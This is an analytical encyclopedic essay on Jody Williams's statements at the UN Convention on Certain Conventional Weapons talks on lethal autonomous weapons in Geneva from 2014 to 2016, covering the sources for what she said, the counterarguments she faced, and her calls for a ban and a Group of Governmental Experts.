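# Jody Williams's statements at the UN talks on autonomous weapons in Geneva

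## The Geneva talks and the record of what Williams said there

Jody Williams is an American peace campaigner who shared the 1997 Nobel Peace Prize with the International Campaign to Ban Landmines. She spoke at three annual meetings of diplomats in the UN building in Geneva, from May 2014 to 2016, on autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human intervention once activated. Campaigners call them "killer robots". Williams argued that governments should ban them before any army fielded one.

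### How the convention works

The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty that bans or restricts weapons with excessively injurious or indiscriminate effects. In April 2016 it had 123 member states, including all five permanent members of the UN Security Council. The CCW is a framework treaty, with general provisions in the main text and the bans and restrictions in separate protocols on particular weapons. Participants in the talks on autonomous weapons repeatedly raised Protocol IV, which states adopted in 1995 to ban blinding lasers before any army had used them in war.

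The CCW's member states meet every year to decide what it will work on next, and they record the decision as a mandate. Mary Wareham's *Report on Activities* (2014) quotes the first mandate on autonomous weapons, of 15 November 2013, which provided for a four-day meeting in May 2014 on "questions related to emerging technologies in the area of lethal autonomous weapons systems". The mandate allowed states to discuss these questions but not to negotiate. Every five years a Review Conference examines how states are carrying out the treaty and, according to SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute, explores the possibility of new protocols. The fifth took place in December 2016.

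States take these decisions by consensus, so one government's objection can stop a mandate that every other government wants. Persuading most governments would therefore not be enough for Williams. The rule also shapes the texts that states do adopt. Wareham (2016), in *Report on Activities*, recounts that at the close of the April 2016 meeting China said it was not satisfied with the proposed recommendations but could live with them. India accepted a reference to weapons reviews only with an added phrase that tied it to autonomous weapons.

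Non-governmental organisations (NGOs) have no part in the consensus. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, the NGO coalition that Williams co-founded, notes in its guide to the CCW that registered organisations may still attend the meetings and speak, usually after the states. In May 2014 the campaign sat behind its own nameplate at the CCW for the first time, and nine NGO statements followed those of the governments in the opening debate. NGOs also hold side events, which are briefings in the UN building that run alongside the official meeting but are not part of it. The campaign's four lunchtime side events that week each drew more than 100 delegates, by Wareham's count.

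### Informal meetings and the Group of Governmental Experts

The talks in 2014, 2015 and 2016 were informal meetings of experts. Invited specialists opened the thematic sessions with presentations, and states and NGOs then commented or asked questions. After each meeting, the chair wrote a report in a personal capacity. States did not adopt it, so it committed no one to anything. The 2016 mandate also let states agree on recommendations for the Review Conference that December, and they agreed on the chair's fourth draft.

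A Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) is the more formal arrangement. Despite its name, it is open to all interested states, including those outside the treaty, and to NGOs. Wareham (2015), in *Report on Activities*, describes it as the CCW's established way of working over the previous two decades, on subjects from landmines to cluster munitions. Its key documents appear in all the official UN languages, which helps more governments take part. The campaign also expected a GGE to aim for an outcome, whereas the informal meetings had aimed only for discussion.

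The Review Conference of December 2016 agreed to begin a formal process, as Reaching Critical Will's *States agree to a formal process on autonomous weapons* (2016) reported, and the GGE first met in November 2017. Digital Watch's *Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems (GGE LAWS)* (2019) describes a mandate to "examine" issues. The move to a formal process did not by itself give the group the power to write a treaty.

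### The vocabulary of the talks

During the informal meetings, states never agreed on what a "lethal autonomous weapons system" was. The International Committee of the Red Cross, in *Autonomous weapons* (2016), wrote of systems that "can select and attack targets without human intervention". The United Kingdom used a much narrower definition, which covered only machines that understand what a commander intends, and why, and then choose their own actions to achieve it. Under the British definition the weapon was hypothetical, whereas Ronald Arkin, a roboticist invited in 2014, thought that autonomous weapons in a broad sense already existed. As a result, delegates who disagreed about whether a ban would come too early were sometimes talking about different machines.

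"Meaningful human control" is the principle that people must keep real control over selecting targets and over each attack. The campaign added it to its message at the suggestion of Article 36, a British NGO. Richard Moyes of Article 36 told the 2016 meeting that such control required predictable and reliable technology, accurate information about the objective and the context, human judgment and action at the right time, and a framework for holding someone accountable.

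Governments disagreed over the phrase. France found it too vague, and the United States preferred "appropriate levels of human judgment", which it applied to the development and acquisition of a weapon as well as its use. The campaign treated a duty to keep meaningful control and a ban on weapons that lack it as equivalent. Pakistan, which also wanted a ban, refused to accept the phrase as a substitute for one. I think the numbers support Pakistan's caution. Wareham reported in 2015 that two-thirds of the states that spoke in the opening debate referred to the need for human control in some form, but a year later she counted only 14 states in favour of a pre-emptive ban.

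The NGO Article 36 shares its name with a legal rule that also came up constantly at the talks. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, a 1977 treaty on the conduct of war, requires a state to check whether a new weapon would be lawful, a process called an Article 36 weapons review. The United States, which has not ratified the protocol but reviews its weapons anyway, explained its procedure in 2015. Its reviewers ask whether the intended use would cause superfluous injury, whether the weapon is indiscriminate, and whether it belongs to a class that the law already prohibits. Each state reviews its own weapons. In 2016 India asked the governments that conduct reviews how many times they had rejected a weapon, and Wareham records no answer.

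### Why delegates had reason to listen to Williams

Before she spoke in Geneva, Williams had campaigned for the treaty banning anti-personnel mines. NGOs formed the landmine campaign in New York in 1992, and the treaty followed in 1997, according to a timeline from Harvard Law School (2022). The Nobel citation credited her and the campaign with a process that "changed a ban on anti-personnel mines from a vision to a feasible reality". The CCW's 1996 Review Conference had adopted a landmine protocol that campaigners thought weak, and Canada then launched the separate negotiations that produced the ban. In 2006 Williams founded the Nobel Women's Initiative with five other female peace laureates, and she spoke at the CCW as the initiative's chair. The initiative helped to found the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, which began work in 2013, and Mines Action Canada's *Non-governmental organizations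 convene to launch Campaign to Stop Killer Robots* quotes her in support of the new coalition. Michael Møller, acting head of the UN Office at Geneva, opened the first CCW meeting on autonomous weapons on 13 May 2014 with an appeal for "bold action", and Wareham reports that he later commended the campaign in an opinion piece for the Huffington Post.

### What survives of her words

Most of the evidence for what Williams did in Geneva comes from her own side. Wareham, who worked for Human Rights Watch, coordinated the campaign and compiled an activity report after each informal meeting. She drew on statements that the UN and the Women's International League for Peace and Freedom (WILPF) had posted online, and on notes that campaigners and Harvard law students took at the meetings.

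The reports are detailed and look honest, and their small errors do little harm to a list of dates. According to the 2016 report, for instance, nine of the campaign's co-founders spoke on the morning of 12 April, but it names only eight. UN Geneva's *Meeting of Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems (LAWS)* (2016), a log of the audio recording, is consistent with eight.

Wareham's accounts of the three meetings directly quote fewer than thirty of Williams's words, none of them from 2016. The longest quotation, a question from 2014, lacks an article ("created weapon"), which suggests it came from someone's notes and not from a prepared text. Wareham, a colleague who shared Williams's aims, paraphrased the rest.

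Better evidence exists for some occasions. Wareham's 2015 report links to a written text of Williams's plenary statement on the UN's Geneva website, and there is a recording for 12 April 2016. UN Geneva treats only the original speech on the recording as the official record and warns that its automatic transcripts may contain mistakes.

### Her appearances, by kind

| Kind | Date | Occasion | Evidence |
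|---|---|---|---|
| Plenary statement | 13 May 2014 | Opening exchange of views | Wareham names Williams |
| Plenary statement | 17 April 2015 | Session on the way ahead | Wareham names Williams and links to a text |
| Plenary statement | 12 April 2016 | General statements, second morning | UN Geneva names only the Nobel Women's Initiative |
| Plenary intervention | 14 April 2016 | Session on human rights and ethics | Wareham names only the Nobel Women's Initiative |
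| Question from the floor | 13 May 2014 | After a debate between two roboticists | Wareham quotes the question |
| Side event | April 2015 | One or more of the campaign's three briefings | Wareham names Williams but gives no day |
| Side event | 15 April 2016 | Briefing on how to move the process forward | Advance invitation |
| Article | 15 April 2015 | Daily bulletin for delegates | Absent from Wareham's list of campaign activities |
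| Press statement | 12 May 2014 | Joint statement by Nobel Peace laureates | Wareham and press reports |
| Press briefing | 11 April 2016 | Geneva association of UN correspondents | Wareham names Williams |

Williams almost certainly delivered both of the Nobel Women's Initiative's plenary contributions in April 2016, since she was its only representative on the campaign's delegation list. The statement on 12 April lasted 6 minutes and 19 seconds, and among the NGOs that morning only Human Rights Watch spoke for longer. Copies of the chair's draft recommendations were already circulating in the room while the NGOs were asking for stronger action. Wareham does not report what the Nobel Women's Initiative said on either day.

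The 2015 side events took place on 13, 14 and 17 April. If Williams spoke on 13 April, that would fit the first side event, which was on the need for new international law. It would not fit that day's official debate, because the Nobel Women's Initiative is not among the six campaign groups that Wareham lists as speaking in it. The article of 15 April appeared in *CCW Report*, the bulletin that WILPF's disarmament project, Reaching Critical Will, produced each day of the meeting.

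Sources differ by a day on the date of the laureates' 2014 statement, which carried the names of 14 individual prizewinners and six organisations. A campaign release in Scoop's *Time for international action on killer robots* dates it to Tuesday 13 May, the day the meeting opened. Common Dreams (2014) had already covered it on Monday 12 May, so the earlier date must be right.

The programme is the only record of Williams's part in the last side event. The invitations that begin with the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots' *Transparency is Not Enough* (2016) list her as the featured speaker for the lunch break on 15 April 2016, a few hours before states agreed on their recommendations. Wareham confirms that the briefing took place, but not who spoke.

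Williams also gave interviews around the time of these meetings, including one to the roboticist Noel Sharkey's podcast in April 2015 and one that Firstpost published a year later as *'Machines can't make life & death decisions'*. She was addressing the press and the public in these interviews, so they cannot replace missing statements to the CCW.

The largest gap in the record comes after 2016. Williams's last dated statement to the CCW is from April of that year, and it is unclear whether she ever addressed the GGE. Wareham finished the last of the three reports in June 2016, about seventeen months before the GGE first met, so the reports cannot cover its sessions.

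## Her answers to the case for the weapons and the case for delay

Williams objected to autonomous weapons first on moral grounds, then on legal and technical ones. She wrote in *Killer robots are not “inevitable”* (2015), her article for the delegates' daily bulletin, that people "must not cede the power of life and death" to machines of their own design. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots' *Second multilateral meeting opens* (2015) quotes her saying the same words at the campaign's opening briefing that week.

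The premise is about who decides to kill, so it does not depend on how well the machine performs. On this view, even a weapon that never hit a civilian by mistake would be wrong.

American diplomats denied that anyone would be ceding decisions to machines. They said in 2014 that machines do not make decisions, because people set the criteria and the machine only matches its inputs against them. On that description, a commander who launches an autonomous weapon has already made the decision to kill. The legal scholar Thilo Marauhn took a similar view, placing the decisive moment at the launch of the attack. The International Committee for Robot Arms Control (ICRAC), a co-founder of the campaign, rejected his view. According to Wareham, ICRAC answered that the authority to decide passes to the machine. ICRAC seems right, since whoever launches such a weapon may not know whom it will kill. The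 same is true of whoever lays a landmine, a weapon Williams had also fought to ban.

The United States had a better reply on human dignity. Williams later wrote in *PART II*, in the Georgetown Journal of International Affairs, that killing by machine violates the right to life and human dignity because machines lack the empathy and compassion that decisions in war require. The U.S. Delegation (2015) agreed that dignity belonged in the discussion but pointed out that armed conflict harms dignity whatever the weapon. Anyone who holds Williams's view therefore has to explain why death by algorithm is worse than death by a shell fired from many kilometres away. Williams mostly treated the answer as obvious, telling Firstpost that the morality of leaving such decisions to machines was "beyond my comprehension".

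Her colleagues tried to give the premise legal force through the Martens Clause, a provision from 1899. The clause keeps people under the protection of "the principles of humanity" and "the dictates of public conscience" where no treaty covers a case. The American delegation answered that the clause does not prohibit any particular weapon, and warned against confusing what is illegal with what is morally undesirable. This objection leaves room for a new treaty, since states can prohibit something for moral reasons even if existing law allows it.

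### The claim that robots could fight more ethically than soldiers

Late in the afternoon of 13 May 2014, the first day of the talks, two roboticists debated the weapons in front of the delegates. Ronald Arkin of the Georgia Institute of Technology spoke for developing them and Noel Sharkey of the University of Sheffield, who chaired ICRAC, spoke against. They had been arguing with each other about this since at least 2010. Arkin, in *Lethal Autonomous Systems and the Plight of the Non-combatant*, sets out his case at length. It runs roughly as follows:

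1. Soldiers have a dismal record of obeying the laws of war. They take revenge for dead comrades, dehumanise the enemy, misread unclear orders and sometimes enjoy the power to kill.
2. A robot would not share these weaknesses. It need not protect itself, so it could hold fire when it was unsure of a target. It would feel no fear or anger, and it need not ignore evidence that contradicts its expectations, a human failing that Arkin connects with the USS *Vincennes* shooting down an Iranian airliner in 1988.
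3. Robots could also have better sensors than people, combine information faster, and report violations by the soldiers beside them.
4. The right standard is the human soldier, not perfection. Arkin sees no fundamental scientific barrier to beating that standard in narrow situations, though "not soon and not easily".
5. A robot that beat it would save civilian lives. There might then be a moral duty to use such robots, so states should not ban them before research has settled the matter.

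In Geneva, Arkin called being human "the weakest point in the kill chain" and said that properly developed weapons could "perform more ethically than human soldiers are capable of". He also said that nobody should deploy the weapons unless they could comply with the law, and he supported a moratorium until states had agreed on definitions and found out whether the humanitarian benefits were real. His own laboratory had only a prototype tested in simulation. He and Williams therefore agreed that armies should not use these weapons yet, but disagreed about whether the halt should be permanent.

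Sharkey's rebuttal was mostly technical. He said that after decades of research and funding, machines still could not reliably distinguish civilians from combatants. The law also requires proportionality, which means weighing the expected military advantage of an attack against the expected harm to civilians. Sharkey argued that this takes an experienced commander's judgment because no formula exists for the comparison.

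He then disputed Arkin's assumption that a single country would use the weapons in limited circumstances. Sharkey expected large-scale investment and mass proliferation, with different countries' machines interacting in ways nobody could predict. He said computer systems were also unreliable and open to outside interference. He outlined five levels of human supervision over targeting to replace full autonomy.

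When the chair opened the floor for questions, the delegations were silent for a while. Then, according to Wareham's report, Williams asked, "when has the military industrial complex ever created weapon specifically to reduce civilian casualties?" Delegates from China, Mali and Sierra Leone spoke next, as did Mark Hagerott of the US Naval Academy. The Chinese delegate, speaking in a personal capacity, worried that "we're trying to design even more lethal ways of killing". Sierra Leone's delegate asked Arkin why he was so optimistic about a machine that could take human life. Arkin had a chance to respond before the session closed, but Wareham does not record what he said. In *Ron Arkin and Noel Sharkey debate lethal autonomous weapons at UN*, Siegel (2014) reports looking for a video the next day and not finding one.

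Williams asked about motive and track record, whereas Arkin had made a claim about what engineers could build. If the answer to her question were "never", his claim could still be true, because a weapon can spare civilians even if its makers wanted it for some other reason.

The United States and Israel made that kind of argument. American diplomats said in 2014 that autonomy in existing systems could improve accuracy, and in 2015 that advances had made weapons more precise and in many ways less likely to cause collateral damage. They thought autonomous weapons might continue the trend. Israel argued in 2014 that a machine would be unemotional and could be more predictable than a soldier, and that its operators could restrict it to certain territory, targets or tasks. Wareham quotes Israel's 2015 claim that "prudent employment" of the weapons might "even promote compliance" with the law.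 Israel has kept to this position. Its *CCW GGE on Emerging Technologies*, a later statement to the GGE, mentions better precision and less risk to civilians, and in 2024 Israel told the UN Secretary-General that such weapons could serve humanitarian considerations as well as military necessity.

These arguments show that Williams's question did not refute Arkin, but they do not establish his conclusion. Precision means hitting the chosen target. An autonomous weapon also has to choose that target, and it can choose the wrong person and hit them precisely. US policy at the time was more cautious than the argument. Without higher-level approval, autonomous weapons could be used only under human supervision to defend bases and crewed vehicles or vessels against sudden attacks, and they could not select people as targets.

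Her question is a stronger objection to another of Arkin's assumptions, that armies would buy the careful version of the robot. His own paper gives reasons to doubt this. He reports that the military expects fewer friendly casualties, more force per soldier, longer reach, faster reactions and greater precision, but protecting civilians is not on the list. He also acknowledges that armed forces might not want robots that can refuse an order, though he believes he has answered this elsewhere. A robot that holds fire when in doubt and reports crimes by its own side would be good for civilians, but a general might well prefer a faster one. The US Army Research Office helped fund Arkin's work, so military money does sometimes go to research on sparing civilians, but that research had not yet produced a weapon.

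Heather Roff of ICRAC raised a related problem two days later. The lawyer Marco Sassòli had told the meeting that robots would not commit rape, and Roff replied that rape in war is often state policy. If a government orders atrocities, replacing soldiers with robots that feel no anger does little to help, and it makes things worse because robots cannot refuse. Roff also disputed Israel's point about predictability, arguing that autonomous systems behave probabilistically.

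### The claim that the weapons are inevitable

Arkin also thought the weapons were inevitable. He reasoned that they offer armies speed, reach and lower costs, and that a ban would be unenforceable even if states enacted one. He cited Pope Innocent II, who banned the crossbow in 1139 with little success. Arkin concluded that states should control how armies use the weapons and that existing law looked adequate for this. Some governments at the 2014 meeting also expected the weapons to be deployed. The Czech Republic assumed that armies would deploy them because they were efficient, and South Africa, which was worried about them, thought deployment "only a matter of time".

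Williams first answered this argument in the exchange with Arkin. According to Wareham, she said that robots might be inevitable but that ceding life-and-death decisions to machines was not. This is a good distinction, because civilian research may well produce machines that can recognise a person and aim at them, but a government still has to decide whether to let a machine fire without further human intervention.

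In her 2015 article, Williams wrote that if something is inevitable, "there is no point in challenging it", and she believed that some of those who kept repeating the word "inevitable" wanted to discourage opposition. Later that year, in VICE's *The Inevitabilities of Killer Robots*, she argued that no army needed the kind of weapons she meant because no army had yet fielded them. Once one army did, its rivals would need them too, so fielding them would create "military necessity where none yet exists". She also blamed defence contractors, whose income depends on continued development.

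This answers anyone who thinks technology leaves governments no choice. But Arkin accepted that international law might stop the weapons and doubted only that anyone could enforce it. To answer him, Williams needed evidence that states can give up a weapon before they have it and then keep their word.

Her evidence was Protocol IV, the 1995 ban on blinding lasers. Human Rights Watch's *Precedent for Preemption*, a November 2015 memorandum to CCW delegates, makes the argument most fully. China and the United States had been developing lasers to damage eyesight, and the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) warned that the weapons would cost no more than an ordinary rifle. Experts at ICRC meetings in 1990 and 1991 had predicted that the lasers' spread would be "inevitable" if states permitted development. Nobody has used a blinding laser in war since the ban.

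The legal scholar Rebecca Crootof argued in *Why the Prohibition on Permanently Blinding Lasers is Poor Precedent* (2015) that the ban on blinding lasers was the wrong comparison for autonomous weapons. She combined her own study of past weapons bans with a similar one by Sean Watts and arrived at twelve conditions that make a ban more likely to succeed. It helps, for example, if the weapon is ineffective or replaceable, its effects are well understood, the ban is narrow, and others can detect violations. Blinding lasers met many of the conditions. Armies could dazzle an enemy temporarily instead, and they kept the right to use lasers for aiming, even if these blinded someone by accident. For autonomous weapons, Crootof found that only one condition, the engagement of civil society, clearly favoured a ban. The others were irrelevant, inconclusive or unfavourable.

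The political scientist Frank Sauer, a member of ICRAC who spoke for it at the 2014 meeting, shares much of this diagnosis. In *Stepping back from the brink* (2021), he describes autonomy as a function that engineers can add to almost any weapon, rather than a category of weapon. An inspector cannot tell from the outside how much a weapon depends on a human operator. Blinding lasers were an "exotic niche capability" that armies could give up without losing much. Armies have much more to lose by giving up autonomy, because it lets one person operate many weapons at once and removes the delay between a remote operator's command and the weapon's response.

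Human Rights Watch had anticipated the objection. It conceded that blinding lasers were a single type of weapon that would not have transformed war, while autonomous weapons were a broad class. But it argued that a ban was more pressing because autonomous weapons could transform war. Crootof was rightly unpersuaded. The scale of the danger is a reason to want a ban, but it does not make governments more willing to accept one and may make them less willing.

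The campaign has a stronger answer to the worry that a ban would also prohibit useful technology. States raised the same concern about lasers in 1995 and dealt with it by prohibiting only weapons designed to cause permanent blindness. Armies went on using lasers to guide weapons, and surgeons now use them to correct eyesight. States could likewise restrict selecting and attacking targets without human control, which would not affect self-driving cars. Sauer recommends a legal duty to keep meaningful human control over the use of force, a version of this approach that doesn't require defining a class of forbidden machines. Crootof also wanted new regulation, though not a ban.

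Williams's precedent shows that states can stop a weapon in development, which is enough to refute the claim that autonomous weapons are inevitable. But it gives little evidence of whether states would stop a weapon their generals badly want, which her argument also needed to show.

### The claim that action is premature

As Williams fairly summarised it in her 2015 article, the third argument was that the technology is so complex that states need more time to understand it before they can decide whether or how to regulate it. She called this "another diversionary tactic".

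France, Russia and the United States gave somewhat different reasons for waiting:

| State | What it called premature or doubtful | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| France | A definition, and any definitive stand | The advantages and disadvantages were still unclear |
| Russia | Legal definitions, and regulation of a "virtual technology" | No working models existed, and there was "no need to hurry" |
| United States | A definition, and any view on where the talks should lead | States lacked a common understanding, and civilian robotics might suffer |

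SIPRI, which is independent of the campaign, also records that France and the United States thought it was too early for a definition. Russia made its remark about virtual technology in a November 2014 speech, quoted in the Arms Control Association's *More Scrutiny for Autonomous Weapons* (2014). A year after the first meeting, the U.S. delegation repeated its position in its *U.S. Opening Statement at the CCW Informal Meeting of Experts* (2015) and asked delegates to increase their understanding instead of trying to decide on outcomes.

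Williams wrote in response that she did not have to be a nuclear physicist to recognise the humanitarian and legal reasons for banning nuclear weapons. The obvious objection is that everyone knows what a nuclear weapon is and what it does to a city, whereas neither was settled for autonomous weapons in 2015. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, made this point to the same meeting in its *Statement to the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons on Way Ahead* (2015), which notes that autonomous weapons, unlike the weapons the CCW had dealt with before, generally did not exist yet and were hard to envision.

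If it is wrong to let a machine decide to kill a person, as Williams holds, better data on the machine's accuracy will not make it right, and there is no reason to wait for the data. But drafting a treaty still takes some technical knowledge, because the treaty must define which machines and decisions it covers. The nuclear comparison also has a political weakness. Crootof cites nuclear weapons as a case where states agreed to regulate what they would not prohibit.

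The charge of diversion is partly fair. Sauer writes that some participants complained about the missing definition to justify delay, and he thinks the search for one was misconceived from the start. The computer scientist Stuart Russell told the 2015 meeting that defining autonomy was "straight-forward" and should not hold up an agreement. In 2014 Austria also called common definitions premature, yet three days later it asked states to freeze their existing programmes and start no new ones, so a government could evidently be unsure of the definition and still want to halt work on the weapons.

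Governments that were unsure about a ban could also take intermediate steps. Sweden proposed that interested states share information, and Poland suggested preventing transfers to "undesirable end users", as Morley reported in *Debate on Autonomous Weapons Resumes* (2015).

Williams's accusation does not fit every state that wanted to wait. She pointed out that some of the nuclear-armed countries leading the development of the technology were the ones calling for more talk. That describes the United States reasonably well, since it and Israel were the only states at the 2015 meeting to say explicitly that they were keeping open the option of acquiring fully autonomous weapons. It fits France less well. France has nuclear weapons and called a decision premature, but it also said that it had no plans to acquire autonomous weapons, and its ambassador had helped to bring the subject to the CCW.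 When Williams later listed the states that used the argument while pursuing ever more autonomy, in the Georgetown Journal of International Affairs, she named the United States, Israel, South Korea, Russia and China, but not France.

The best argument against waiting is that by the time states understand autonomous weapons well, their armies may already depend on them. Human Rights Watch (2016) wanted a ban before the technology entered military arsenals, and even China, which did not commit itself to a ban in 2015, said that precautions were better than dealing with the aftermath. One of Crootof's twelve conditions supports this argument, since it requires that armed forces have not already integrated the weapon.

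## What she asked states to do and how she spoke to them

Williams first asked states to ban the weapons pre-emptively, before armies had them. In a press release from the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots (2014) on 12 May, the day before the first meeting, she said that talking about the problem was "a good place to start". But she thought a ban was urgently needed to avoid a future in which "compassionless robots decide who to kill on the battlefield".

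The joint statement by 20 Nobel Peace laureates came out the same day. According to the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots' *Nobel laureates call for killer robots ban* (2014), Williams also delivered it in her remarks to the meeting. Wareham's report covers only Williams's exchange with Arkin and a complaint about the choice of speakers, so the laureates' text is the best guide to what else she told states that week.

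In that text, which appears in Afri's *Nobel Peace Laureates Call for Preemptive Ban on Autonomous Weapons* (2014), the laureates endorse the campaign's goal of a ban and call it "unconscionable" to expand research into such weapons. They expect a new arms race and worry that leaving the killing to machines might make it easier to go to war and shift the burden of conflict onto civilians. These are predictions about consequences, whereas Williams's own objection is moral.

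Many of the signatories had ties to Williams or to the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots. Seven of the 14 individuals, including Williams, belonged to the Nobel Women's Initiative. The six organisations included the landmine campaign, which she had coordinated, and the Pugwash Conferences, which co-founded the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots. The signatures of the four former presidents (Lech Wałęsa, Oscar Arias Sánchez, F.W. de Klerk and José Ramos-Horta) are better evidence of support beyond the usual disarmament groups.

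The campaign had been asking for a ban since its launch in April 2013, and Ecuador, Egypt, the Holy See and Pakistan called for one in the opening debate in 2014. Williams added the laureates' backing, which she and other laureates renewed at a summit in Rome that December.

### From a ban to a Group of Governmental Experts

By April 2015 she was losing patience with discussion. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots (2015) quoted her on the first day of the second meeting as saying it was time "to move from talking about this challenge to taking action". She specified the action four days later, on 17 April, when she spoke in the plenary for the Nobel Women's Initiative and her "sister Nobel Peace Prize Laureates" and urged states to establish a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE).

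As far as the record shows, Williams had not asked for a GGE before, but her colleagues had. Human Rights Watch (2014) asked at the first meeting for a GGE that would work for several weeks with a view to negotiating a ban. In the session where Williams spoke, Human Rights Watch (2015) asked again, this time for a group that would meet for three to four weeks in 2016 and eventually lead to a new Protocol VI. Wareham's summary of Williams's statement gives no such details.

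A GGE is much less than a ban, but the April meeting could not adopt a ban or anything else, and states might agree to a GGE at their annual meeting in November. Several governments, including Austria, Germany and Pakistan, had already asked for one that day. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots wrote in a web post that most states in the session had explicitly done so. This seems overstated, since Wareham counted "at least a dozen" out of 28 in her report that June.

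In November states chose a third informal meeting instead, so the request was still open when Williams returned in April 2016. The evidence for what she asked for that week is indirect. Wareham writes that all the NGO speakers argued for a ban, and these must have included the Nobel Women's Initiative. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots' *Moving Forward with Momentum* (2016) announced a side event on the process for dealing with the weapons, with Williams as the featured speaker. In an interview with Firstpost, she was "guardedly optimistic" that states would agree on a group of governmental experts (GGE). She was speaking to the press rather than the meeting, but her remarks about recommendations due "this week" show that the talks were still going on. She most likely asked states for both a ban and a GGE, as the rest of the campaign did.

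### The dispute over weapons reviews

In her statement of 17 April 2015, Williams also worried that the CCW would deal only with transparency and Article 36 reviews, which she did not consider "a proper response to tackling the myriad issues" that the weapons raised. Her objection, as Wareham reports it, is hard to understand without knowing what other delegations had proposed that day.

The main proposal came from the United States, which wanted states to agree in November on either a set of best practices or a political declaration that would lay out a review process for all weapons. The document would only require a state to review an autonomous weapon if the state was considering acquiring one, and would not endorse such weapons. American diplomats called this an interim step and said it would not replace further discussion. Germany proposed that the CCW start with a framework to help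 countries set out their national policies and make them more transparent. The Netherlands wanted to discuss peer review of the Article 36 process.

The American proposal had advantages. It covered all weapons, so states didn't have to define autonomous ones first. Not all states conduct reviews, as India pointed out a year later, and a common procedure might have led more of them to do so. A serious review can also consider more than the law, and the Netherlands told the 2014 meeting that its own committee considers ethical, technical, social and political questions too.

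Reviews also suited governments that did not want a ban, because each would still judge its own weapons. Britain argued in 2016 that a pre-emptive ban was unnecessary as long as states made sure a weapon could be used lawfully before approving it.

A review can stop one government from fielding a weapon that its own experts find unlawful, or make it limit how the weapon is used. To review an autonomous weapon, those experts must first work out how it will behave. The United States said in 2016 that checking whether a weapon was predictable and reliable enough was particularly important for autonomous weapons, and Israel called reliability and predictability the "end goal" of a review. The ICRC had asked in 2014 how anyone could adequately test a weapon whose effects were hard to predict. New Zealand wondered whether states had the technical knowledge to tell if a breach of the law had occurred.

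Even a technically perfect review would leave other problems. Australia asked in 2014 whether two states could reach different conclusions about whether the same weapon was autonomous. They could, and nothing in Article 36 would settle the disagreement. China complained in 2016 about the "deficiencies" of reviews as "unilateral self-discipline mechanisms". Brazil doubted that Additional Protocol I was relevant to machines at all, because it seemed to describe human actions.

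The ICRC welcomed the attention to national weapons reviews but said on 17 April 2015 that encouraging them was "not a substitute" for considering options at the international level. It wanted the CCW's member states to address the "legal and ethical limits to autonomy in weapon systems". A national reviewer applies existing law to one weapon. Reviewers in Washington or London cannot decide for other states how much autonomy is too much, and if the objection to a weapon is moral, existing law may contain no rule for them to apply.

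Reaching Critical Will's *Statements to the 2015 CCW Meeting of Experts* (2015) lists Williams's organisation directly after the ICRC, so she seems to have spoken next. Her objection was close to the ICRC's, and closer still to those of her colleagues. Human Rights Watch said in the same session that transparency was "not nearly enough", and ICRAC said that transparency alone was not a sufficient means of regulation.

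In the Firstpost interview, Williams said that talk of transparency and Article 36 "makes me want to scream!" If the United States and Russia each program a swarm of autonomous jets, she argued, neither will tell the other how its swarm works, so nobody can predict what will happen when the two meet in battle. This is a better argument than any Wareham quotes from her plenary statements, because it identifies something that a national review cannot test even if the reviewers are honest and competent. Sharkey had raised the same problem of interacting machines in 2014, though not as an objection to reviews.

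Williams's worry was reasonable, although the United States had never asked the CCW to focus *solely* on reviews. When every decision needs consensus, states may adopt an interim step and then never agree on the next one. India, which did not support a ban, warned that talking only about transparency would legitimise production of the weapons. Pakistan also feared that the CCW process might legitimise the weapons, and called reviews a "purely national exercise".

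Some other opponents of transparency had different motives. China, Belarus and Russia all called transparency premature. Russia also doubted that countries developing the technology would be open about it, because commercial interests and competitive advantage were at stake. Williams made a similar point to Firstpost about military secrecy, but she saw it as a reason for a ban, while Russia did not even say whether it would support a GGE.

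Williams may not have fully noticed that states could accept one of her two points of 17 April without the other. Germany supported a GGE, but it wanted the group "to discuss and propose transparency measures". States could therefore have created the formal group she asked for and had it work on transparency, which she thought was an inadequate subject.

### Her tone

Williams was blunter than most speakers at UN meetings. She asked Arkin a hostile question in 2014, and in her 2015 article she called the plea for more time a "diversionary tactic" and criticised nuclear-armed states for making it. When she listed for Firstpost the countries that liked the idea of killer robots, she began with "my country", the United States.

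She could also be generous. In *Statement by Jody Williams, Nobel Peace Prize Laureate* (Williams, 2015), written for an occasion outside the CCW that October, she called the start of the talks "remarkably fast, in diplomatic terms", though she gave her own campaign much of the credit.

Wareham, who usually spoke for the campaign in plenary, was more diplomatic. In *Statement by the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, CCW Annual Meeting*, Wareham (2015) thanked the states for the opportunity "to say a few words", introduced the coalition, and then offered "a couple of comments". The first was that states should do more than tread water, which was plainly a criticism but one a diplomat could listen to without taking offence.

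The difference in style is clearest where the campaign and Williams used nearly the same words. In October 2015 the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots (2015) told a committee of the UN General Assembly that it had commended states for deciding quickly to start the talks, but was increasingly concerned that the CCW process was "aiming too low and going too slow". Six months later Williams told Firstpost, "They are aiming low and moving slow, purposely." A government could agree with the campaign's criticism of the process and promise to do better, but by adding "purposely" Williams accused governments of bad faith.

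Some of the difference comes from the audience, since she was talking to a journalist. Her quoted words from the plenary of April 2015 are no harsher than what Human Rights Watch said in the same session. A year later she may have been less restrained. She told Firstpost that she had said in her opening statement to the CCW that the "obfuscation and confusion is purposeful". If she remembered correctly, she made this accusation directly to the delegates. Her recollection is the only source, but the UN recording of 12 April 2016 should make her account easy to check.

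Williams sometimes made the same points as other speakers, but less politely. During the 2016 meeting Gro Nystuen, an invited expert from Norway, told delegates that states usually settle the definition of a weapon at the end of treaty negotiations. Williams told Firstpost the same thing that week and added that the arguments over definitions were "just ploys". Nystuen's point is a reason to start negotiating without a definition. Williams was also making a claim about the motives of those who refused, which may well be true of some of them but is much harder to prove.

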